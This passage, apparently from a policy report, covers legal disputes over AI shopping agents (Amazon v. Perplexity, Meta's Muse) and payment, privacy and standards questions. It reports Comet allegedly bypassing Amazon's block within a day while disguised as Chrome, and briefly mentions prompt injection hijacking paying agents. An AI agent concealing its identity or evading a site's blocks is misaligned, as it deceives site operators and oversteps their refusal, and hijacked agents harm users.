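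Amazon and the makers of shopping agents are also competing for the same customers. Perplexity argued in November 2025 that Amazon was more interested in showing adverts and sponsored results than in making shopping easier (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product would threaten Amazon's advertising income. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and had been testing a feature called Buy For Me that buys goods from other companies' websites.

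Amazon says agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants' agreement. The comparison is weaker for an agent that uses a customer's existing account, because using one resembles asking an assistant to place an order. But unlike a human assistant working for one person, a popular agent could place orders for millions of customers and steer them towards its maker's partners.

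Amazon also has reasons unrelated to advertising for restricting agents. It has to deal with fraud and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing, and it can't easily investigate an order if the agent hides its identity. These concerns would justify requiring agents to identify themselves and perhaps refusing insecure ones, but they don't by themselves justify refusing every competitor's agent.

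### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* also reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's chief executive did not deny that Comet was using Amazon's store without identifying itself. In October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as a Chrome browser.

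Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law, seeking damages and an order to keep Comet out. Besides alleging unauthorised access, Amazon said that Comet put customers' data at risk and misused Prime membership benefits, according to Customer Experience Dive. Perplexity replied that Amazon was denying people the right to have an assistant act for them.

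Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). On this view, the user's consent was not enough once Amazon had objected.

The judge relied on a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, in Facebook's lawsuit against Power Ventures. The company had used people's Facebook accounts with their permission, and the court ruled that it broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the injunction also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction while it considered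 Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either anti-hacking law.

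The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose users to prosecution for asking an agent to shop, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. When a criminal law is ambiguous, US courts generally choose the interpretation that favours the defendant.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, FindLaw reported. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

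The lawsuit continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that did not match what Perplexity's own servers do. The accusation could matter a good deal because the Ninth Circuit's ruling depends on what those servers do. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so it did not decide the whole case, and Amazon's contract claims involve questions the appeals court did not resolve.

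### When the user agrees and the site objects

The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity was not the one gaining access, so the court did not need to decide whether a user's consent overrides a website's refusal under the CFAA. McCarthy (2026), who welcomed the decision, points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court expressly left other kinds of liability open. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

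The ruling may therefore move the legal risk from the agent's maker to its user. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's terms on agents address customers who use or allow them, and argues that customers, if anyone, break those terms. Amazon would most likely respond by blocking the agent or suspending the customer's account. Losing an account over one delegated order would still be a serious penalty for someone with years of purchases on it.

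In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman describes a dilemma. If sites can ban agents through their terms, people may unknowingly break contracts whenever they delegate a chore. If sites can't refuse agents at all, they lose a tool against hostile automated traffic. A possible compromise would let sites demand identification and reasonable security but limit their right to exclude agents that meet those conditions. That would probably require new law or a decision by competition authorities.

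The ruling also gives less protection to Muse and dots than to Comet. Both have cloud computers, so when one opens Amazon in its cloud browser, a machine run by the agent's maker contacts Amazon directly. Wilson Sonsini advises makers to avoid this kind of connection. A court might therefore treat Meta or OpenAI as the party gaining access, even though the user gives the instructions. If so, the law would favour agents on the user's own computer, where a hijacked agent may be able to reach the user's other files.

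Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's shop from it. Amazon told customers in a message that an unauthorised agent violated its terms. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. Both companies' statements could be true, because login details could be stored where the agent can't see them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

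### Who pays for a payment the user didn't want

US and EU payment laws predate personal agents, and how they apply mostly depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. Three cases need separate treatment: a thief uses stolen card details, an agent misunderstands its user, and an attacker hijacks an agent that has permission to pay.

In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. A user who asked an agent to buy ink will therefore struggle to call the $118 order unauthorised, even though the agent exceeded the budget. The user could dispute the charge if the shop had sent the wrong goods, but it sent what the agent ordered. The user would probably depend on the shop's return policy, because US federal law gives no general right to return online purchases.

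Regulation E limits how much a customer can lose to unauthorized debit card payments and bank transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning of it owes at most $50. Waiting longer can raise this to $500, and a customer who doesn't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

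A hijacked agent is hard to fit into these rules. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal makes it using login details obtained from the customer through fraud. If a criminal persuades customers to send money themselves, the payment usually counts as authorised. In a prompt injection attack, the criminal gets the agent to send the money without obtaining the login details or persuading the customer to pay. A court could compare the agent to a stolen card or to a customer who fell for a scam, and the customer's refund could depend on which comparison it chose.

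In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or login, and all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. The bank has to prove its case, and a record that someone used the customer's login is not necessarily enough. EU law doesn't state whether giving an agent a bank login counts as gross negligence.

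Under another EU rule, a customer who authorises a card payment without fixing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the shop takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected. This might cover a purchase by an agent that was given a vague instruction to buy ink. It is less likely to help a customer who signed a mandate with a clear limit that the agent respected.

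EU consumers also have 14 days to return most goods bought online without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for postage. Returning the multipack would cost less than disputing whether the agent had authority to buy it. The right generally doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, which are among the more expensive things people ask agents to buy.

Recovering money from the agent's maker may be harder. The law firm Bristows warns that customers may have very little recourse against AI suppliers under their contracts. A new EU law on defective products will cover software sold from 9 December 2026 and allows compensation for destroyed personal data. Someone whose agent permanently deleted their private emails might have a claim if they could show the agent was defective. The law does not cover purely financial losses, such as money spent on an unwanted order.

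### Personal data

EU data protection law doesn't apply to people who handle personal data for purely private purposes, so someone who asks an agent to sort emails from their family probably has no legal duties to the relatives who wrote them. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, which needs a lawful reason to process the messages even though the relatives never signed up for its product.

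The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published its early views on agentic AI in January 2026. It emphasised that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. It also worried that makers might define an agent's purpose so broadly that the agent could collect far more data than a task required. The same concern underlies the security principle of least privilege, so narrowing an agent's access would help both privacy and security.

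In February, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on systems holding private or confidential data. The warning was practical security advice and doesn't settle who is responsible when such an agent leaks a friend's message. That question is particularly difficult with OpenClaw because users install and configure it themselves.

### Whether to standardise now

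The history of email supports the case for early standards. The 1982 standard for sending email had no reliable way to verify the sender. Engineers added checks decades later, but many mail systems were slow to adopt them, and fraudsters still exploit the gaps. If millions of agents start shopping before websites can identify them, website operators will have to guess which visitors are agents and may block legitimate ones or admit dangerous ones.

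Without common standards, access may also depend on private deals between large companies. PPC Land reported in 2025 that Amazon was talking to possible partners about outside shopping agents. A new company with a secure agent might not be able to negotiate with thousands of shops, but it could implement a public specification.

The case for waiting is that designs are still changing quickly. MCP's authorisation rules date from March 2025, and its developers had revised them substantially by November. Payment mandates are at a similar stage. They record what the user and the shop signed, but defences such as CaMeL also need a record of where each piece of information came from. If shops build their checkouts around today's mandates, adding that information later could be slow and expensive.

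A premature standard could also exclude people who run their own agents. A shop may accept signatures from OpenAI and Google but have no reason to trust an individual OpenClaw user's key. The shop's safest rule would be to admit only agents from large companies, which would protect those companies from competition.

These objections are much stronger for records of consent than for signed requests. Signing web requests is well understood, and a site can verify a signature without deciding whether the agent understood its user. To design a common record of consent, people must decide what the user has to see, how precise a permission has to be and what happens when the agent has been misled. User studies and courts have only begun to answer those questions, so companies could adopt signed requests now while they keep testing different kinds of mandate.
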